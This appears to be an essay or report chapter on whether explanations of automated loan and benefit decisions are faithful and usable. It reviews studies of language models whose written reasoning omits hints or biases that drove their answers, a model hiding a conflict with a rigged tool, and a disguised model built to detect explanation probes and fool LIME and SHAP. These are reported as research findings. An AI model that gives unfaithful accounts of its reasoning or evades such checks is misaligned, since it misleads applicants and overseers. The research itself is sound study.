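Between 2019 and 2022, several studies weakened researchers' trust in methods that compute explanations after the fact. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six of these methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to the same model outputs. One model was a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant to predict their risk score from the COMPAS reoffending tool. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the facts' importance in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on data about German loan applicants, which included 20 facts about each person.

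Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often found that explanation methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards denying a loan under one method and against denying it under another. In a separate survey, 86% of the responses about how to settle such conflicts were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that the respondent had no answer.

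Disagreement between the methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, because they can measure different things. Similarly, different baselines gave different main reasons for the refused loan.

A dishonest lender can also design a model to defeat these methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a model that sorted German loan applicants into good and bad customers by gender alone, and disguised it. LIME and SHAP generate imaginary applicants that tend to look different from real ones, so the researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart. The model then used gender to classify real applicants and loan payments as a share of income to classify imaginary ones.

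The disguise changed LIME's main reason from gender to loan payments for 91% of the test applicants, and it removed gender from first place in SHAP's list for 85%. The version that fooled LIME still made all of the original sexist decisions, while the version that fooled SHAP matched the original on only 80% of applicants. *SHLIME* (2025) is one of the later attempts at a defence. Anyone who counted approvals by gender would also notice this particular fraud without needing an explanation.

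*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes a more worrying argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone committing fraud. When developers debug their own model, everyone wants the explanation to be informative. But a lender explaining a refusal expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, and it can choose among many respectable methods and settings. For a common type of model trained on the German data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. They argue that a complicated model's decision generally has no single "true" reason against which anyone could check the lender's choice. They conclude that these methods can't achieve the law's aims for explanations, and that a society unwilling to give lenders this discretion should require models that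 people can read directly.

This seems right about choosing explanations but too pessimistic about checking them. "Without the missed payment, we would have approved your loan" is a definite claim that anyone who can run the model can quickly test. The test won't show whether the lender passed over a more useful explanation. A rule set in advance for choosing the explanation would help with that, as would a full list of inputs like the one Colorado will require.

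More recent work has tried to narrow the choice. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. That would make letters more consistent, but two methods can agree and still omit the same factor. Shanklin and colleagues instead base the choice on the explanation's purpose. They examine a proposal by researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo to use Shapley values to pick the reasons for credit denials. The bank's illustration uses a favourable profile as the baseline, at the 75th percentile on every input, but Shanklin and colleagues prefer a baseline close to the approval threshold.

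When inputs act together, there may be no single right way to divide their effect among them. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley's rule splits the 4 points equally, so the first two inputs get 2 each, and a notice limited to two reasons lists the late payments and the applications. But correcting the figure for credit use would remove all 4 points. If that figure is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it, even though the lender has correctly applied a respectable method.

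### Language models that explain themselves

A language model that assesses an application can also write out its reasons, before or after its answer. Reasons written before the answer are called a chain of thought. Both kinds are much easier to read than a list of Shapley values, but nothing in the way the model generates them guarantees that they describe how it reached the decision.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can leave out what drove its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and added a bias to the prompt. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, the worked examples all had "A" as the correct option. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points because the models followed the bias, and they wrote reasoning to support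 the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer. The researchers added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and selected the cases in which the model had used the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's notes in 39%. Notes that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity did not explain the omissions. Training Claude to rely more on its notes made them include the hint more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

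Anthropic acknowledges that these quizzes were contrived, and that the questions may have been too easy for the models to need their notes. Both models are also old. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download and found that they acknowledged hints at a much wider range of rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Part of the variation comes from how acknowledgment is measured, though. Young reports that three ways of deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same answers.

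Which text the applicant gets to read also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the working notes with the final answers in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced one of 12 such models. In 55.4% of these cases the hint was acknowledged only in the notes, and in 11.8% it was acknowledged in neither text. A lender that copies only the final answer into its letter may therefore leave out the only acknowledgement of what influenced the decision.

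Asking the model to explain a decision later is an unreliable way to learn what drove it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into a model's working notes, such as an instruction to avoid naming Einstein. The insertions reliably changed the answer, but the model rarely mentioned them when asked to explain itself. A reviewer who asks a model why it refused an application a month after the refusal should expect a fluent reply that may be inaccurate.

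*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, uses the prediction test and finds that models' explanations do help others predict their behaviour. About 7% of explanations from leading models and about 15% of those from small models led every predictor to the wrong answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) also finds that larger, more capable models score higher on faithfulness, although some of the measures depend heavily on how wordy the explanations are.

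These findings are compatible with the poor results on hints, because an explanation can describe a model's usual behaviour quite well and still omit the unusual factor that decided a particular case. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single run is weak evidence either way.

Training may help models report what drove their decisions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for mentioning an inserted fact if, and only if, the fact changed its decision. That is a sensible target, but a lender would still have to check whether the model does the same for facts that nobody inserted.

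### Loans, jobs and benefits

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unmentioned influences in decisions much closer to the refused loan. Their software works in stages:

1. A language model reads a few applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision.
2. Software writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute.
3. The model under test decides both versions and gives its reasoning.
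4. The researchers count the pairs with different decisions and test whether the differences lean one way.
5. If they do, and no more than 30% of those pairs cite the attribute as a reason, the software reports it as an unmentioned influence.

One study tested seven models, most of them from 2025, on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. In lending, five of the seven favoured women without citing gender, and three favoured applicants whose applications showed better English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where it changed the decision. In one pair of applications, adding a single sentence about the applicant's religion turned a refusal into an approval. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan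 and as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved it.

To check their software, the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes, secretly or openly. The software detected 85% of the secret biases and never flagged an open one as secret. Its main weakness is that changing one attribute can change others, as when a first name suggests both gender and age. A filter for this problem removed 42% of the proposed attributes, but some flawed pairs probably remained. The effects were also small, and not every unmentioned influence is unlawful. For example, a lender may have good reason to consider how carefully someone fills in a form.

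Other work suggests that such influences are common. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) finds that 29 models making hiring decisions across 177 occupations favour women and Black candidates and penalise disabled candidates.

Public benefits raise a different problem, because fixed rules often determine the decision and a language model only writes the explanation. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. One model, Gemma-4-12B, correctly explained that the assets were too high but did not mention the home.

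Arunkumar V tested 20 models, including recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on seven sets of rules, and checked whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the refusal. Where there were several grounds for refusal, the leading commercial models passed this test 92% to 99% of the time and small open models 23% to 70%. With four or more separate grounds, the leading models' average fell to 84%. The reasons given in the failed explanations were usually true, so checking their truth did not catch the failures. Telling the models to name every rule that applied helped considerably, especially with the weaker models.

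The test concerns recourse, but the same omission can defeat a challenge. Suppose the agency has overvalued the family's assets. The family appeals and proves the error, then learns that the agency would have refused them anyway because of the home. If the agency was also wrong about the home, the family needs a second appeal and may have missed the deadline by then.

### What an unfaithful reason costs the applicant

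If the lender's letter gives our applicant's debt ratio as the only reason, she will probably check the ratio, find it correct and give up. If the letter gives length of employment instead, she may use her only review on the wrong point. In both cases, the wrongly recorded missed payment stays on her file.

An unfaithful reason can also hide an unlawful one. Shanklin and colleagues point out that Congress required American lenders to explain refusals partly to discourage discrimination, on the theory that people who must state their reasons are less likely to act on bad ones. This deterrent fails if a lender can refuse someone for her religion and write "debt ratio" as the reason. With a language model, this can happen without anyone at the lender intending it. The employee who sends the letter may believe the stated reason, and the applicant sees an ordinary financial reason that matches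 her file. The EU's Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", but an applicant won't ask a court to enforce that unless she has some reason to be suspicious.

Lenders can avoid much of this by separating the decision from the writing. If a formula decides and a language model only drafts the letter, software can compare every stated reason with the formula before the letter goes out. Arunkumar V similarly recommends building explanations of eligibility decisions from the rules that produced them. If the language model makes the decision, the lender has no formula to compare with. The lender can measure how often the model's stated reasons are accurate across many test cases, but it can't promise an applicant that the reason in her letter is the real one.

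### Whether people are any better

A common reply is that people rationalise too. In a study published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right. They explained their choices by citing quality, and when the researchers asked about position, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Similarly, a loan officer who rejects an applicant because he dislikes her accent may sincerely believe that her debts were the reason.

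The reply is right about people and is a good argument against demanding perfect self-knowledge from AI systems, but it does little to justify letters that misreport what drove a decision. The law has never relied entirely on people's accounts of their own minds. Courts test stated reasons against the evidence and can question the person who gave them. Bordt and colleagues add that people who explain themselves repeatedly have an incentive to be truthful, because others will stop trusting them if they aren't. That incentive is much weaker for a single letter to a refused applicant.

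Models are also far easier to test than people. A lender can have a model decide the same application thousands of times in an afternoon, changing only the name, but can't make a loan officer forget an application and decide it again. The lender has more reason to test a model too, since one model may decide every application the lender receives. The weakness of human explanations is therefore a reason to test decisions this way where possible.

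A lender can fairly argue that the real cause of a refusal doesn't matter if the stated reason would have justified it alone, but only if the lender applies that reason to everyone. If it refuses everyone with a debt ratio above 0.50, an applicant at 0.60 would have been refused whatever else influenced the model. In the example from Arcuschin and colleagues, the model approved an application with the same debt ratio once a sentence about religion had changed, so a limit on that ratio can't have decided the case.

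## Why a trace of the model's workings is not yet a reason

Testers who change a model's inputs can catch a false reason, but they can't see what happens between the input and the output. Researchers have also begun to record the computations inside a language model that lead to a particular output. This record is called an internal trace. If a lender could attach a trace to every refusal, applicants would no longer have to trust its account of what drove the decision. But so far these traces are partial and hard to read, and even a perfect one would leave out most of what a court looks for in a reason.

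### How researchers build an attribution graph

The best-known traces are attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called activations. It updates these numbers layer by layer. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and a set of artificial neurons processes the information at each token. A single neuron usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so a plain record of neurons would mean little to anyone. The researchers get around this in six steps:

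1. They train a substitute for the neurons. It consists of units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to one concept, such as Texas. (The researchers call these units "features", but they are not the inputs that go by that name in credit scoring.)
2. They run the text through the model and note which features are active. They keep the model's attention as it was and add a correction wherever the substitute's numbers differ from the original's.
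3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
4. They remove the parts that contributed little.
5. They group similar features by hand and label the groups.
6. They suppress some of the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The graph has four types of node: the tokens of the text, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible next tokens. The link from one node to another has the size

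A = a × w

where a is how active the first node is and w is the weight of the connection. The loan formula works the same way when it multiplies an income of 50 by 0.04 and gets 2.0. The links that lead into a feature add up to its total input, much as the terms of the loan formula add up to the score.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, with 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph contained a path that led from Dallas to Texas and then, combined with the idea of a capital, to Austin, as well as a shortcut that skipped Texas. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the original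 model, and not just the substitute, used the Texas step.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, a graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Without the corrections, the largest substitute for a small test model picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Removing minor parts typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained, but can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Each graph also covers only one token. If a model writes a page of notes and then the word "refused", a graph of that word does not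 explain how the model produced the notes.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, it combines the results of two parallel paths to get 95. One path is approximate and adds something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described the school method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when the researchers traced the 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a separate process. The model's account of this ordinary sum was untrue even though, unlike in the experiments on hints, nobody had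 planted anything for it to leave out.

However, the schoolbook method in the model's reply does prove that 36 + 59 is 95, and anyone who doubts the answer can follow the steps, even though the model didn't get the answer that way. The trace describes the model's actual computation fairly well, but someone who wanted to know whether 95 was correct would do better to add the numbers up.

### Putting activations into words

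Attribution graphs take a trained researcher to read. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that produces ordinary text instead, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The tool consists of two copies of a language model trained together. The first copy turns an activation into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match, on the theory that if the second copy can rebuild the activation, the description must contain much of its information. After training, the rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

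The descriptions can reveal things that the input doesn't state, such as a user's gender or occupation, which the model could infer from context. They also contain false claims at a substantial rate. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king the text never mentions. The researchers therefore trust the general themes more than the details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, recommends confirming findings by independent methods. It adds that readers can check an invented detail against the original text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch.

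One investigation shows how such a check can work. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this account.

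Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, raise the more basic question of whether such descriptions contain anything about the model that a reader couldn't get from its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given only the input would probably do well on several of their tests. Their experiments on the model's behaviour are more convincing. In one, the instructions offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, then converted that edit into a change in the model's activations and applied it. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

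These tools are improving quickly. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a better method for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation, though they ask readers to treat it like an early result from a lab meeting. But researchers have become less hopeful about getting a complete trace. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand models fully, which has proved difficult, towards work that can improve safety within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that put activations into words, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring of deployed models on them, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic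 Vision for Interpretability*.

A lender that relied on such a tool to explain refusals would be expecting more of it than its makers do. But the need for such tools may grow. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the written reasoning a lender can read may come to include less of what drove the decision.

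### What a perfect trace leaves out

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and could record every step from input to output and label each one correctly. We already have that record for the refused loan. The model has three inputs, and the line 0.2 + 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.2 is a complete trace of how it reached her score.

Suppose her namesake, who did miss the payment, applies for the same loan with the same income and debt ratio. The two traces would be identical, even though by the lender's own standard it is right to refuse the namesake and wrong to refuse her. A trace begins with the input, and whether that input is true depends on the creditor's records.

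A trace also can't establish what a rule means. In *Vavilov*, the parties disagreed about the meaning of an exception in the citizenship statute, and a complete record of the registrar's brain activity would not have settled that. The EU's Court of Justice has likewise held that handing over an algorithm does not explain a decision.

The weight of −0.8 shows how much a missed payment matters to the model, but not why it counts under the rule. Suppose a new law forbids lenders to consider payments missed more than three years ago, and the missed payment on file is four years old. The computation would not change when the law took effect, but it would become unlawful.

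Organisations often don't explain why a rule applies to a particular case, even when the law requires it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give people a statement of reasons when they remove a post or restrict an account. *Record Sufficiency* examines 25 such statements from 25 platforms, and in 18 of them the platform's own text didn't explain why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which the author then checked. The platforms needed someone to write a sentence connecting the post to the rule, which they could have done however opaque their models were.

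A court would also look for an answer to the applicant's arguments, and the trace of her refusal was complete before she had made any. If the lender used a language model, it could run the case again with her letter in the input and trace that run. The new trace might show whether the letter affected the outcome. If it had no effect, the model probably did not use her arguments. An effect would not show that the model had answered them, because it might approve her for the letter's good English without addressing her point that the debt belongs to someone else.

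Finally, somebody with the authority to decide has to take responsibility for the result. A reason commits the lender to treating similar applicants the same way, as Schauer argued. A trace makes no such commitment because it only describes one computation on one input. The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, whose work is discussed in *Record Sufficiency*, suggests that English law may need a way for a named decision-maker to show that they did more than adopt the system's output. A trace of the model cannot show this because it does not record what the decision-maker did with the output.

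### How and why

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that explaining an algorithm's decisions isn't enough to make them legitimate. The decisions must also be open to justification and challenge. They see explanations and justifications as different in kind. *Record Sufficiency* adopts the distinction developed in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026), in which an explanation covers how a decision came about and a justification covers why that particular decision is acceptable. Henin and Le Métayer also designed a system called Algocate. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, it generates evidence for and against a decision by reference to norms.

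*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people who want to contest a decision need to see the rationale as well as the system. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) adds that the decision-maker and the person affected may disagree about what a useful justification is. For example, the lender may think it has justified a refusal by showing that its threshold limits losses, when the applicant wants to know why the lender believes she missed a payment.

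A justification doesn't have to include an explanation, though some writers treat explanation as one part of it. The model's answer about 36 + 59, for example, justifies the sum without explaining how the model got it. The law usually requires a public authority to have acted on the reason it gives, and requires that reason to be a good one. A trace can support the claim that the authority acted on that reason, but not that the reason is good.

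For the refused loan, the trace, the factor and the reason look like this:

| | Applied to the refused loan | What the lender must add to get to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.2 + 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.2 | A case to compare hers with, and plain words for the inputs |
| Factor | "One missed payment on your file lowered your estimated chance of repayment from 73% to 55%." | The lending rule, why it counts missed payments, a finding that she missed this one, and a person who answers for the decision |
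| Reason | "We refuse applications below 60%. We count recent missed payments because they suggest difficulty with repaying. You missed a payment to this creditor in March, and your income doesn't make up for it." | |

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout of arguments makes the last step clearer. An argument has a claim, data that support it, a warrant that allows the step from the data to the claim, backing for the warrant, and conditions that would rebut the claim. The questions a decision record should answer, according to *Record Sufficiency*, resemble this layout. The missed payment is only data. The lender's policy on missed payments is the warrant, and the law that allows the policy is its backing. The rebuttal is that the payment was someone else's.

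The reason in the table is false, since she never missed that payment. It is still much better for her than the trace, because the lender has now made a claim about her that she can show is wrong. The trace gave her only a correct sum, 0.2 + 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.2, which she can't dispute.

### The case against explanations for ordinary users

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) doubt that computed explanations can function as legal reasons at all. They identify four purposes behind the law's demand for reasons: to make decisions better and more just, to give people a fair chance to challenge them, to respect the autonomy of those involved, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. They conclude that explanations aimed at ordinary users serve only the last purpose.

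They argue that giving reasons improves decisions by putting pressure on the person who decides. An official who must explain herself slows down and considers what colleagues and reviewing courts will think, and an algorithm does neither. As for challenges, they argue that techniques such as SHAP give only a clue to what drove an output, which an expert must then turn into an explanation, and that some people may struggle even with a bar chart. When no human decides, there is no decision-maker whose autonomy can be respected. They also doubt that a machine can show respect for the applicant's autonomy, but they leave that question open.

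Wasserman Rozen and colleagues worry that machines may serve the remaining purpose too well. Language models write persuasive explanations even for wrong answers, and the paper cites research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. It also cites a survey of hundreds of papers, up to 2017, which found that research on persuading users and winning their trust grew quickly while research on making systems transparent levelled off. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that a right to an explanation could in some cases do people more harm than good, though they admit that they have no alternative to offer.

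Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that a duty to explain might influence the people who design a model, but they expect little from it. That seems too pessimistic, because a lender's staff have to defend their choice of inputs.

They also underrate clues such as "Missed payments: 1", which is all our applicant needs. Huang and Grote define contestability in terms of information rather than explanation for roughly this reason. Their example is a measure of the model's uncertainty about a decision, which doesn't explain the decision but can help someone argue for overturning it.

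Their warning about authority is much harder to answer. An applicant who gets a fluent letter about her debt ratio, with her own figures in it, may well accept a refusal she would have disputed if the lender had given her no explanation.

### Traces as evidence

People may still want a trace as evidence, even if they accept that it isn't a reason. Lindsey writes that investigations into AI misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which circumstances drove its decision. A court hearing a discrimination claim against a lender has to answer a similar question about the lender.

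A medical example from Lindsey and colleagues shows what such evidence might look like. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check for, and it suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed that features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy which the prompt did not name, had led to the suggestion. Pregnancy contributed most to activating these features, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

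In a loan case, the hidden concept might be the applicant's religion. If suppressing that concept inside the model turned a refusal into an approval, the lender could hardly claim that the debt ratio alone decided the outcome. A simpler test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, is to delete a sentence about religion from the application. A trace is more useful when there is no such sentence to delete, such as when a model infers an applicant's gender from her writing as a whole.

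Traces can also cast doubt on a stated reason. In another medical example, a man had become tired and breathless, with swollen ankles, and the model proposed asking about chest pain. It listed his symptoms and wrote that chest pain could point to an acute heart problem. In the graph, the features for that problem received only weak input from any of the symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell what had activated those features.

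Evidence from a trace is better at exposing a factor than at ruling one out. A forbidden factor may be missing from a graph because it sits in an error node, works through attention, or was so small that it was removed with other minor parts. A lender that traces a refusal and finds no sign of religion therefore has only weak evidence that religion played no part. Finding the factor isn't conclusive either, because a model can represent someone's gender without using it. Only an intervention that changes the decision shows that the factor mattered. Even then, the finding is like a reason in that it helps the applicant in court only because a law forbids lenders to use that factor.

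### Judging a reason on its own terms

Some philosophers think the inner workings matter much less. *Justifiability and AI* proposes that people can trust a reliable model whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can readily understand it, and that explaining a decision doesn't generally make it more just. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that people who want to contest a decision gain more from understanding why it is supposed to be correct than from seeing how the algorithm works. Anyone would check an answer to 36 + 59 by looking at why it is supposed to be correct, and courts have always treated human judges' decisions the same way, without examining the judges' brains.

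The approach works well for our applicant because the statement "You missed a payment in March" is false regardless of how the model used it. A misread statute or an invented precedent, like the one in *Horvath*, is also an error regardless of how the model used it.

Judging a decision by its stated reason works badly when the file would support either result. In the pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model gave a respectable reason both times, and someone who read each letter on its own would have accepted both. *Vavilov* rules out decisions reached on an improper basis, but a language model can find a plausible reason to refuse in almost any long file. *Justifiability and AI* itself leaves open whether anyone should automate justifications.

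The true cause of a decision matters more when the rule leaves more freedom. If a lender applies a fixed formula and threshold to everyone, an ombudsman can check a refusal by confirming the inputs and redoing the calculation, and a trace would add nothing. But when a language model assesses the application as a whole, many outcomes are defensible, so an applicant who suspects a forbidden ground needs evidence of what actually caused the model's decision.

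## Whether the person affected can understand and use it

An applicant can receive a true account of why she was refused and still not know what to do with it. One way to judge whether an explanation is intelligible is to see whether, after reading it, she can spot an error, name a ground for challenging the decision, and say what evidence would support her. Researchers more often ask people whether they feel they understand, are satisfied, or think the process seems fair, but the answers are a poor guide to whether anyone could use the explanation in a challenge.

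### Three things a reader should be able to do

After spotting an error, the applicant still has to name a ground for challenging the decision. To do this, she has to state the error as a claim that the lender must answer, such as "this debt isn't mine".

Knowing what evidence would help is often harder. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skill service jobs with employers that used personality tests. If he learned that a better test score would have got him an interview, he would still have to show that his disorder lowered the score and doesn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs that helped with the second point, but someone else with the same score and explanation might have none. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) treats "explanation without evidence" as a separate way for challenges to fail, in which people learn why they lost but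 can't verify or dispute the reason.

A lender could test its refusal letters on volunteers. With their consent, it could plant one false entry in a copy of each person's file, send them a refusal letter, and count how many find the entry and ask for the right document.

### Feeling informed

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment relevant to how refused applicants see such decisions, in which 267 people were told about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan. Some participants saw how much each fact had counted and what would have changed the result, while others saw only which facts the bank had asked for. The researchers also varied whether an employee checked uncertain cases, whether Kim could contest the refusal, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday.

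The explanations made people rate the information Kim received as much fairer, and accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors didn't explain. A chance to contest the decision accounted for about 14% of the corresponding variation in ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. People doubted that Kim had a voice in the process, even when Kim had a right to contest. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice −1.84 without that right, and −0.81 or −0.65 with it, depending on the type of appeal.

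These results are good evidence about perceived fairness, but they can't show whether anyone would have caught a mistake. Kim is fictional, so no participant could check the bank's facts against personal knowledge. In a separate paper, *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) criticises studies that treat explanations as ends in themselves and wants researchers to consider them together with the right to contest.

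Expert ratings have a similar weakness. State and colleagues showed legal experts explanations of two loan refusals, one based on a correct prediction and the other on a mistaken one, and the experts' answers hardly differed.

People can also be satisfied with an explanation that contains no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose the best ages for imaginary people to claim Social Security, the US state pension. During ten practice rounds, a third got no explanations of the right answers and a third got real ones, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. The rest got "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but add nothing, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual".

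In a test without help, people who had received real explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 after none. Their error was significantly smaller than that of people given empty explanations. It was not significantly smaller than that of people given none, although they did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were real or empty.

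People who received empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice rounds than people who received nothing. But Shymanski and colleagues also describe earlier work in which empty explanations raised trust in a health recommendation system as much as real ones did. In another study, they raised trust only when people believed a human had written them. This is a concern when software writes letters for an employee to sign, because recipients may believe the employee wrote them.

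"Your application did not meet our lending criteria" is an explanation of this kind. A lender that surveyed its customers might find they didn't mind it.

### Explanations that language models write or discuss

Language models can turn a chart of factors into ordinary sentences, and people like the result. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, August 2026), 128 people saw seven explanation charts, once alone and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction by 0.26. The increases were largest among people who seldom used explanation tools.

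Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood more. The text may also have raised trust for another reason, since the researchers had told the model to explain how the system helps users and to include any known improvements in accuracy. The text about faulty circuit boards, for example, ended with a statement that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A lender could easily add a similar paragraph to a refusal letter without helping the applicant at all.

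Letting people ask questions doesn't clearly help either. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided on loan applications with advice from an AI system. Their understanding was only slightly better with a chat interface than with a dashboard of charts. They accepted wrong advice too often with both, and more often when the chat ran on a language model. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand something. The participants acted as lenders, but an applicant under the same illusion might accept a wrong refusal.

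In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether people can find errors. They trained a model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so that it made systematic mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong winds. Participants studied charts of how the model worked, with help from either a chat assistant or a fixed page of questions and answers. Later, without help, they correctly answered 48% of questions about the model and 33% of questions about where it went wrong, compared with 20% and 17% expected from guessing. Participants did equally well with either kind of help, but with only 42 of them, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

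Participants spent over an hour on the study on average and still missed two thirds of the model's weak spots. But finding a systematic fault in a model is much harder than noticing that an explanation includes a debt you never had.

### What people ask for

Interviews give a better idea of what people want to know. For *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 24 people from a job agency and from an apartment complex inhabited mainly by retirees. Each participant could question a researcher about an AI system, either one that predicts employment or a health wristband for elderly people, before deciding whether an institution should adopt it. Those who thought the system was risky asked why anyone wanted to use it, while those who thought it was fairly safe asked how it worked. The answers made participants more confident, but they had trouble finding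 the information they needed and judging how much they had understood. Some tried to leave it to somebody else to understand the system.

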